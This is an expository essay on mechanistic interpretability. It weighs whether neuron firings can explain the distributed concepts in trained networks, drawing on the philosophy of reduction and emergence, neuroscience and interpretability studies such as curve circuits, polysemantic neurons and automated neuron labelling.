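# Can Neuron Firings Explain the Distributed Concepts of Trained Neural Networks?

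## What does it mean for a neuron to fire and for a concept to be distributed?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates by passing numbers through many small arithmetic units called neurons. Such networks label photographs, predict how proteins fold and, as large language models, write text. Engineers can read every number inside a network, but they cannot explain how it does most of what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the internal parts of trained networks, though people in and around the field disagree about how far this can go. The firing of neurons produces everything a network does, but most of the concepts it works with are each spread over many neurons, and some may not match any existing word.

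### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that sets how large the rest of the sum must be before the neuron responds. In the simplest design, f is a threshold: the neuron outputs 1 if the total exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. A common later choice outputs 0 for any negative total and the total itself for any positive one. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. For example, if a neuron of the later kind has weights 2 and −3 and b is zero, inputs of 1 and 0 give an activation of 2. Inputs of 1 and 1 give a total of −1 and so an activation of 0, because the second input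 outweighs the first.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input, so later neurons can respond to combinations of what earlier neurons respond to. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cars. It combines input from neurons that respond to wheels, provided the wheels are at the bottom of the car, with other visual signals. The car neuron and the wheel neurons are concept detectors, parts of a network whose activity rises when a certain concept is present. A concept here is any property or category that the network's internal states distinguish, whether or not people have a name for it. A detector can be a single neuron or a pattern of activity over many neurons.

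A large language model has billions or even trillions of parameters (the weights and the constants b together). Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values and then train the network to predict the next word of a piece of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. Training repeats this trillions of times. The developers chose the layers, the data and the algorithm, but they didn't write a procedure for rhyming or for adding two numbers. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

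In an image network, the firings typically run once, from the first layer to the last. In a language model, they also run along the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes activations layer by layer at every token. The computation for each token also uses activations from the tokens before it, so a "not" early in a sentence can affect the activations at the end. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. A program outside the network picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again.

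Neurons in a brain send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, whose timing can carry information, so a neuroscientist might take "sequence" to mean a series of spikes over time. An artificial neuron of the usual kind produces only a number, with no pulse or timing. "Earlier" and "later" in the sequence refer to the order in which the computer does the calculations.

### Local and distributed representation

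The obvious way for a network to represent many things, such as words, faces or positions on a screen, is to give each one its own unit. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. This sharing of units makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time, because if a unit takes part in representing a hundred concepts, knowing that it fired tells us very little about which concept is present.

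Hinton and colleagues argue, under the name coarse coding, that a network might use such a scheme because it is efficient. Suppose 100 units, each either on or off, must record the position of a dot on a square. The local scheme divides the square into a 10 by 10 grid and gives each cell one unit. A dot that moves straight across the square passes through ten cells, so the units can distinguish ten positions along the way.

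Each unit could instead cover a large circle, with a radius of two cells and a randomly placed centre, so that the circles overlap. Wherever the dot is, it lies inside about a dozen circles and turns on their units. Each of these units locates the dot only roughly, but the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. A straight path across the square runs through every circle whose centre lies within two cells of it, which makes about 40 circles and 80 edges (ignoring the borders). The same 100 units now distinguish about 80 positions along that path instead of ten.

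In general, the accuracy for a point in a plane grows with n × r, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the circles. For a feature with k independent properties, it grows with n × rᵏ⁻¹. An edge in three-dimensional space has six properties, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues call the common intuition that larger circles make the code less accurate entirely wrong.

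This scheme works only if few things are present at once, because two dots close together switch on overlapping sets of units and the pattern no longer shows where each dot is. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the gap between dots. Similar things also have similar effects on whatever comes next, since they switch on nearly the same units. This overlap causes interference between unrelated facts but is useful for related ones. For example, when a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, without any extra mechanism.

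Items without a position can be represented the same way. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the item present is the one that all the active units' sets share. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. Although there were enough units for one per word, after training each unit took part in many words and each word used many units. The network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas in a local scheme it would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word.

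That was a toy example, but researchers have since found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, in large modern networks. They suspect superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons.

### Reduction and emergence

A reductionist explanation accounts for a whole by the properties of its parts and their connections. Mechanistic interpretability is reductionist in this sense. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the field as explaining a network's behaviour through interactions between lower-level components.

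The connections between units matter as much as the units themselves. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny language whose strings consist of w or l, then i or e, then g or f. Only "wig" and "leg" are words. If an output unit takes its input straight from detectors of single letters, no choice of weights will make it fire for both words and stay off for every other string. For "wig" and "leg" both to pass the threshold, the weights of w, i, l and e plus twice the weight of g must total more than twice the threshold. But the non-words "weg" and "lig" use the same letters between them, so at least one of those passes too. Adding a unit for the pair "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem. Each letter detector has a clear meaning, but a list of those meanings leaves out what makes a string a word. A reductionist can accept this, as long as the explanation may include the pair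 units and the connections.

Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the whole as dependent on its parts but with some autonomy, which reductionism denies it. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of emergence. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle, and weakly emergent if it follows from those facts but is surprising. Chalmers's example of weak emergence is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules about their neighbours. Patterns called gliders move across the grid, which few people would guess from the rules even though it follows from them.

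Chalmers puts neural networks on the same list, as systems whose high-level behaviour follows from simple units, "perhaps with great difficulty". He accepts consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence. He also observes that weak emergence depends partly on the observer, because it involves what someone finds surprising. Calling a network's abilities emergent in this weak sense means that their derivation from the parts is long or far from obvious. The abilities can still be explained, and the term leaves open whether a shorter derivation exists.

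### What "explained" can mean

People who say that the firings explain a network's behaviour may mean that the firings determine the output, that they let someone predict it, or that they make it understandable. Arguments on this subject often shift from one of these claims to another.

Nobody disputes that the firings of an artificial network determine its output, and the debate is about prediction and intelligibility. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as deterministic functions. Researchers know the weights exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can repeat any experiment perfectly. Chance enters only when a program outside the language model picks a token from the output probabilities. This determinism also rules out strong emergence in the network's behaviour, since anyone with the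 weights and a computer can work out what the network will do.

People want to predict what a network will do without running it, especially on inputs that nobody has tried. According to Quanta Magazine, recorded activations and parameters are little help with new prompts. Peter Park, in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), suspects that this will not change for very advanced systems. He borrows the notion of computational irreducibility from ecology. A system is irreducible if no simplified model can reach its future state without going through all the steps in between. If advanced AI systems are irreducible, the most efficient way to find out what one will do is to run it. Commenters on his essay replied that this rules out only detailed predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can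 predict that it will win. Park grants that coarse predictions can hold up, though he expects them to be narrow in scope.

Intelligibility means that a person who studies the firings can understand why the network gave its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical or mathematical implementation. For a neural network, the implementation is a long series of matrix multiplications, and researchers know essentially everything about it. They don't know the algorithm, and often don't know the goal. On their account, a good explanation compresses many observations into something shorter that a person can use. Being shorter is not enough, because a zip file is also shorter than its contents but doesn't help anyone understand them.

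Prediction and intelligibility don't always go together. An oracle that is always right predicts without explaining anything. Park quotes ecologists who say they can often explain a chain of events in an ecosystem quite well in hindsight but still fail to predict the next one. People can also be mistaken about whether they understand something. Hinton and colleagues warned that even people who set every connection in a network by hand may only think they understand it if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

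### The two sides

Sceptics hold that a network's abilities arise from very many interacting detectors, most of which no one could put into words, so explaining what individual neurons mean will never fully explain the network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) groups AI models with the weather and living organisms as complex systems that scientists do better to study from the top down. Remmelt, in messages from 2022 posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that people can interpret only a tiny portion of the ways a network's components can function, because those ways depend on context and multiply as components combine.

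Optimists think that networks can be divided into parts that people can describe, and that the methods for finding those parts are improving. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he would bet strongly that researchers will be able to reliably diagnose problems inside advanced models within five to ten years. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), from EML Munich, reports recurring patterns in the joint activity of many units, which the researchers interpret as concepts.

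The two camps disagree less about single neurons than this suggests. AI Frontiers also recommends looking for meaning in patterns over many neurons, and hardly any optimists still expect one neuron per concept. The camps disagree about whether such patterns break down into parts that a person can understand, and whether those parts explain enough of the behaviour. AI Frontiers calls it an assumption that AI models contain processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a similar idea as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They add that without this principle, mechanistic interpretability has no prospect of success.

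## Is a complete record of firings already an explanation?

Anyone with a network's weights and a complete record of its firings can check every step from input to output. Many philosophers deny that this is enough for an explanation. They argue that an account of the smallest parts can be true in every detail and still fail to explain why something happened. The argument is older than language models, and its standard examples are pegs, money and minds.

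### The peg and the hole

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch passes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this. The cube's face is slightly smaller than the square hole, but its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round hole.

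Someone could instead list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate what happens when they meet. Putnam held that this list explains nothing, or is at best a "terrible" explanation, because nearly everything in it is irrelevant. A rigid peg made of another material would have different particles but still get stuck in the same hole. He thought a more general explanation, one that covers more cases and still holds when the details change a little, is objectively better.

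Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying that the peg fits the square hole because it is green explains nothing, since the colour has no effect on the outcome, whereas the particles do. Scientists who look for the chemicals in smoke that cause cancer are also working at a lower level, and their findings would still explain cancer even if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens. If Sober is right, the firings and weights together do explain each output of a network, but the explanation is too long for anyone to use.

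### Many ways to realise one thing

A related argument concerns general laws. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, attacked the idea that every science must eventually reduce to physics. Take a law from economics or psychology, which says that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it, a physicist needs three more laws:

S₁ ↔ P₁

S₂ ↔ P₂

P₁ → P₂

P₁ and P₂ are kinds of physical event. The laws with double arrows, known as bridge laws, match each higher-level kind to one physical kind. The last law is a law of physics that links P₁ to P₂.

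Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, and he accepts that every such exchange is a physical event. But some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description of all these events would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and it would have to include every kind of money that could ever exist. No law of physics contains such a list, so the bridge law is missing.

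Different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level kind, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Fodor thought this applied to psychology as well as economics, because brains may achieve the same psychological end by many neural means, and computers may achieve it without neurons.

The same could hold for a trained network. If it recognises sarcasm through one set of firings in a film review and a very different set in a political speech, a general statement about how it recognises sarcasm can't be a statement about particular firings. Experiments would have to show whether the two sets have something in common, and Fodor himself said that his reasons were not conclusive. Sober also points out that the arrangement that realises a property on one occasion can still explain what happened then. Multiple realisability is therefore a much stronger argument against using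 firings to explain a general ability than against using them to explain a single output.

### Levels and patterns

David Marr's three levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks, show what else a person might want to know. When a calculator works out 27 + 15, its goal is to find the sum. Its algorithm might be to add 7 and 5, write down 2, carry 1 and then add the tens. Its implementation is a set of changing voltages. An abacus could follow the same algorithm with beads, and another calculator could reach 42 by adding 1 to 27 fifteen times. Since the levels can vary separately, someone with a perfect record of the voltages still has to work out that the machine is adding and that it carries.

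Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) is the usual answer to the suspicion that the higher levels are only a convenient way of talking. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, take from it the idea that a pattern is any non-random arrangement within a system. An arrangement is non-random in this sense if some description of the data is shorter than the data written out in full. If such a description exists, the pattern is real, even if nobody has noticed it.

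The gliders that Chalmers mentions are a good example. A full record of a grid of 100 by 100 cells over 200 steps has two million entries. If the grid contains only a glider, a person can replace all of them with the glider's shape, starting point, direction and speed of one diagonal cell every four steps. This short description may be useful even if it sometimes fails. A forecast of the glider's path will be wrong if something else gets in the way, but it takes almost no work to make. On Dennett's view, then, a statement about a network's algorithm can describe something real about the firings without mentioning any of them.

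### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to get from a complete record to the higher levels in a system whose workings engineers already understood. They took the chip from an early Atari games console and studied it as neuroscientists study a brain. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording used a simulation built on this wiring to read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

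They began by switching off transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Losing any one of a smaller group kept only some of the games from starting. The transistors in this group carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need when it starts and another doesn't, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

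Then they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons tuned to a stimulus. They found some with strong tuning, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they showed as examples had a direct role in setting that brightness.

Methods that combined many transistors did somewhat better. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers for immediate use, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the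 decoder.

Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on the contents of the registers and fetches the next one. They also learn that the registers and the arithmetic unit consist of smaller circuits, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording had enough information to simulate the chip perfectly, and so to predict it, but none of their analyses recovered this account.

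I would not read this as proof that no method could have worked, and neither do they.

They recorded only the first moments of three games, so the data left out much of what the chip can do. They also suggest that ablation might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. Researchers who study artificial networks can often arrange this by choosing their inputs. The chip's engineers can also explain it in terms of its parts. The study is therefore evidence against reading an explanation directly from recordings and single ablations, but not against explaining a system by its parts.

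### Neurons or populations

Neuroscientists disagree about which parts an explanation should start from. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing which nerve cells connect to which. Its supporters expect explanations of thought to have the same form, showing how particular neurons transform the signals they receive and pass them along particular connections.

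The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, starts from the activity of a whole population of neurons. If each of 1,000 neurons has its own axis, their firing at any moment is one point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A Hopfieldian explains behaviour by the paths this point takes as the firing changes and the regions where it settles. These paths and regions can often be described with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

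Experiments in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving show how the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian accounts differ. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one brain area respond to motion and send signals to neurons in another, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second area show no such build-up individually, and researchers see it only when they combine the neurons' activity. Hopfieldians conclude that the accumulated evidence is a property of the population as a whole.

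When monkeys made mistakes in a memory task, the activity of a population of neurons in their prefrontal cortex varied in fewer independent ways. Hopfieldians use this loss of dimensions, which is a property of the population and not of any single neuron, to help explain the mistakes. The pair units in Hinton and colleagues' "wig" and "leg" network can be explained in a similar way. They add axes to the space of single letters, which lets a flat boundary separate the two words from all the other strings.

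Hopfieldians agree that neurons and their wiring produce the movement of the point, but they think the movement explains the behaviour, while the wiring explains the movement. Sherringtonians accept that populations carry information and want to explain this by the wiring. The two sides could therefore agree on every firing and still disagree about what explains the behaviour. Interpretability researchers use both approaches. Kästner and Crook expect them to look for parts that include circuits, which are groups of connected units, and subspaces of a population's activity.

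### Does predicting every firing show what caused what?

Grasso, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) object on other grounds to treating the record of firings as an explanation. They accept that someone who knows how every unit works can predict everything the system will do, but deny that this person thereby knows what caused what. They argue against causal reductionism, the assumption that once each neuron's firing has a cause, nothing remains to explain causally.

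Part of their case is hard to dispute. Suppose neuron A makes both B and B′ fire, and B makes C fire. B and B′ always fire together, so a recording of B′ predicts C perfectly. But forcing B to fire makes C fire, while forcing B′ to fire has no effect on C. Researchers couldn't learn this from the firings alone, however many they recorded. They would need to intervene or look at the connections, and they can do both with an artificial network.

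The bolder claim is that groups of neurons have causes of their own. Grasso and colleagues imagine frogs that eat small bugs on their left or right. The frogs jump over a dangerous "super-bug", a left-bug and a right-bug joined at the tail. One species has three central neurons, one for detecting each of left-bugs, right-bugs and super-bugs. Another species has only the left-bug and right-bug detectors but behaves identically. A super-bug makes both detectors fire, and the frog jumps over it.

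Someone who explains the three-neuron frog one neuron at a time will name the super-bug as a cause, because it sets off its own neuron. The same person will say of the two-neuron frog only that the left half of the bug set off one neuron and the right half set off the other. This explanation leaves out the super-bug, although the two-neuron frog detects it just as well.

Two half-frogs, each with a single central neuron, could sit side by side in front of a super-bug. If one jumps left and the other right, both escape by luck. The neuron-by-neuron account is the same as for the two-neuron frog, but nothing here detects super-bugs. To tell the cases apart, Grasso and colleagues separate the two neurons in a model and check whether this makes the cause or the effect less probable. It does for the two-neuron frog but makes no difference for the half-frogs.

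A reductionist can also tell the two-neuron frog from the half-frogs if the explanation includes connections. Both detectors in the two-neuron frog take input from a shared middle sensor, while the half-frogs share nothing. Grasso and colleagues' measure can itself be computed from only the wiring and each unit's response rule. The frogs are a good argument against only giving each neuron a separate cause, but the missing detector follows from facts about the parts.

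Another of their examples shows how much depends on their definition of a cause. Units B and B′ are both on, and then C and C′ both fire. C′ always copies B′, while C follows one of three rules. The table lists the earlier states of B and B′ (1 for on, 0 for off) that fit each observation.

| Rule for C | States that fit C firing | States that fit C′ firing | States that fit both | Does the pair have a cause of its own, according to Grasso and colleagues? |
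|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy B | 10, 11 | 01, 11 | 11 | No |
| Fire if B and B′ are equal | 00, 11 | 01, 11 | 11 | Yes |
| Fire if B and B′ are both on | 11 | 01, 11 | 11 | No |

In every row, anyone who knows the two separate facts can work out that B and B′ were both on. A rule about which mechanisms count as irreducible gives the pair an extra cause only in the middle row. That rule comes from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, and a reader who doesn't accept the theory has little reason to accept the extra cause.

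### What philosophers of mechanism mean by an explanation

Philosophers who study explanation in biology reply more generally that a list of small events is not a mechanistic explanation. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), draws on William Bechtel, Robert Richardson and Carl Craver. On their account, scientists begin with something to explain, such as how an animal sees edges. They break the task into smaller tasks (decomposition) and find the parts that perform them (localisation). The explanation describes the parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the result.

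Each part may have a mechanism of its own. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step or explain it by the channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. The explanation stops at parts that people in the field find unproblematic, and it leaves out whatever makes no difference to the result. The engineers' account of the Atari chip has this form.

Kästner and Crook give an example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues studied a group of neurons in its early layers that detect curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe it. Filters for simple stripes feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and those combine into curve detectors. To check this description, the researchers used it to set the weights of a blank network by hand,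 which a list of firings would not have shown them how to do. The resulting curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did.

The circuit is tiny compared with a language model. Kästner and Crook consider the objection that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is hopelessly complex. They answer that nobody has to examine the parameters one by one, because patterns involve many parameters at once and may recur throughout the network. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of a network's components is enough when the components are as small, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza agrees that single neurons make poor units of explanation, but finds circuits and patterns of activation more promising.

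Craver's standard is also demanding, since a full mechanistic explanation must include every relevant part. Rabiza concedes that explanations of neural networks don't meet this standard, partly because they omit the physical computer. He calls them mechanism sketches, which leave out some of the structure on purpose.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the network differently from someone who wants to detect deception, and lower levels are no more real than higher ones. They conclude that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism made against them in AI Frontiers.

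That seems right if the charge is that researchers confuse a list of firings with an explanation. But the field is still reductionist in the broader sense of explaining a whole by its parts and their connections, and Kästner and Crook see no conflict between such methods and understanding a system as a whole. There is still doubt about whether large networks have suitable parts. The designers of the Atari chip gave each module a job, whereas training rewards only the right output and doesn't require any part to have a job that a person could identify. The curve circuit is good evidence that some such parts form anyway, at least in the early layers of an image network. But if most of a language model's units change roles from one input to the next, researchers using decomposition and localisation may find few suitable parts, whatever level they choose.

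## Do single neurons stand for concepts?

A few neurons, in brains and in artificial networks, come close to having one fixed meaning, but most do not. If every neuron had one, single neurons would be the simplest starting point for an explanation, because researchers could label them all once and then read the concepts off the firings. Even among neurons with a clear label, some matter little to what the network does.

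### The case for single neurons

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). Under this doctrine, what a person perceives at any moment corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Critics often attack a more extreme version, the "grandmother cell", which would fire for a person's grandmother and for nothing else. Barlow instead expected several neurons to represent a scene together, each with its own meaning.

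In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons that looked much like grandmother cells. They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of people with epilepsy. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name, but hardly at all for other people. Her face and her written name look nothing alike, so the neuron can't have been responding to a shape.

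CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, has neurons that respond to a subject whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or written text. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) mentions one for Halle Berry. Gabriel Goh and colleagues, who discovered these neurons in 2021, describe another that responds to Spider-Man, real spiders and the word "spider".

Researchers have tested the curve detectors of InceptionV1 more thoroughly than almost any other artificial neurons. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt them by hand and had a computer adjust an image until one of the neurons fired as strongly as possible. The resulting image was full of curves at one angle. The photographs that made the neuron fire most had curves at that angle too, as did the artificial drawings that activated it. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector stopped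 firing as the detector for the next angle started. They also traced the connections forwards and found that later neurons combine the curve detectors into detectors for circles and spirals. Any one of these tests could mislead on its own. For example, a neuron might fire for photographs of curves only because it responds to something that often appears with them, but then it would not fire for a drawing of just a curve.

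Recent work on monkeys also supports Barlow's side. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1, where neurons respond to simple edges, and V4, a later area. Software wrote short descriptions of what excites or suppresses each neuron, and an image generator turned the descriptions into new pictures. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the pictures meant to excite the neuron drove it above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images. Random images did this for only about 10%. However, the method relies on computer models of the neurons, called "digital twins", and the descriptions are of combinations of form, colour and texture rather than concepts like Halle Berry. The test also doesn't rule out that quite different pictures might excite the same neuron.

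### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The three have no obvious common feature, so the neuron is polysemantic. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes such neurons as a fundamental problem for using the neuron as the unit of interpretation, and attributes them to superposition.

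One response is to list all of a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this with several language-model agents. One suggests broad descriptions based on texts that make the neuron fire, others break these into simple pieces and sort the pieces into separate meanings, and a last one rewrites each description until it fits the activations better. Such a list is more accurate than one vague phrase, but people still have to look at other neurons to tell which meaning applies.

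Some neurons only appear to have a single meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the language model BERT using a common method, which is to collect the sentences that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. They often found a clear pattern, but sentences from a different collection of text could show an equally clear but different pattern for the same neuron. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English, so a neuron with a complicated response can look simple within it. They found the same effect for directions that combine many neurons, so studying combinations instead of single neurons doesn't avoid the problem. The curve detectors are safer from this mistake because researchers also tested them on artificial drawings.

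*Local vs distributed representations* compared how well people can make sense of single neurons and of patterns of activity across many neurons. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier, the researchers used the images that activated it most to find a pattern of activity across its layer. In three experiments with a total of 560 participants, people saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or pattern and nine that hardly activated it, then picked which of two further images belonged with the first nine. They did better with patterns than with neurons, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Switching off a pattern also generally lowered the network's score for its answer more than switching off a neuron did. The researchers warn that the task measures how alike the images look, which is only a loose stand-in for whether people understand the neuron or pattern.

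### Responding, coding and representing

People also disagree about what a neuron would have to do to stand for a concept. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in a 2009 article, thought the critical question was whether a neuron "codes for" more than one thing, and that it didn't matter much if it responds to several.

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest that he uses it to refer to where a system's knowledge is stored. In a model of reading from 1981, each word has its own unit, but the unit for "blue" responds to two words because the input "blur" also partly activates it. The model's knowledge that "blue" is a word is nevertheless stored only in that unit's connections, and without that unit the model would no longer treat "blue" as a word.

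If that is what Bowers means, recordings of neurons can't settle the question, because distributed activity can come from knowledge stored in either way. Plaut and McClelland also think the recordings are weaker evidence than they look. In one study of monkeys, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another, and nobody knows how it would have responded to other faces. Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves later estimated that a familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, where such cells are found. That is about two million of the region's roughly one billion neurons, and they concluded that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 objects.

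Bowers suggested that these 50 to 150 might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland point out that the estimate is based on the share of distinct things a neuron responds to, which is at least 0.2%. If that share were a single thing, a person could recognise at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

They also ask what counts as "one thing". People recognise a slice of toast they have never seen, so a toast neuron would have to stand for a whole class. But there are many kinds of bread and many ways to toast it. However someone divides the slices into classes, some that share a neuron will differ in ways that sometimes matter. If overlapping patterns of neurons represent the slices instead, two slices can share most of a pattern and differ in the rest. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron raises the same difficulty, since whether it is polysemantic depends on whether spiders and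 Spider-Man count as one concept.

The philosopher William Ramsey made a more basic objection in 2003, which Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, sets out and extends. Ramsey complained that researchers usually assume neurons represent things and ask only how they do it. He thought the best defence of this assumption came from Fred Dretske, who held that an internal state X represents Y if it meets three conditions:

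- X is present when Y is present and absent when Y is absent.
- Y causes X, or is a necessary part of its cause.
- X has the function of carrying information about Y.

Many things meet the first two conditions without representing anything, so the third is needed to rule them out. Dretske thought that evolution or learning could give a state this function. His example is a kind of bacterium whose tiny internal magnets line up with magnetic north, which is also the direction of deeper water with less oxygen, where the bacterium thrives. Natural selection connected the magnets to the parts that propel the bacterium, and Dretske concluded that the magnets represent oxygen-free water.

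Ramsey replies that the magnets are only a link in a chain of causes. They steer the bacterium, but nothing in it uses them to find anything out. By the same reasoning, researchers who show that a neuron responds to cars and affects the output haven't yet shown that it represents cars. Salay goes further and argues that no neuron can be a detector on its own. A magnetised rod is a metal detector only if someone uses it as one, and whether a neuron is a detector likewise depends on the system around it.

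I think whether single neurons stand for concepts matters less for prediction and control than for what people may conclude about a network's "mind". Someone who wants to change a network's output needs to know what makes a neuron fire and what its firing causes, but doesn't need to know whether the neuron also represents something. But a neuron can respond to a concept without affecting how the network handles it, and experiments can test for that.

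### Do selective neurons matter more?

Ari Morcos and colleagues ran such experiments in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They gave each neuron in several image classifiers a score for how strongly it prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that fires only for cats scores 1, and a neuron that fires equally for everything scores 0. Morcos and colleagues then ablated neurons and found that removing selective ones reduced the network's accuracy no more than removing ones without a clear preference.

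That result seems to count against explaining a network by its most readable neurons. But in similar ablations the same year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that removing one neuron could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. A neuron's selectivity also helped predict how much it mattered to a single class. A cat neuron may well matter for recognizing cats, even if removing it hardly changes average accuracy over a thousand classes.

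### Labelling every neuron automatically

Because nobody can study hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes an attempt to have GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 first reads some passages that strongly activate a neuron (five passages of 64 tokens each, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026)) and writes a short description. Then GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It is given only the description and some further text, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. Finally, a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the description did not help predict the real activations.

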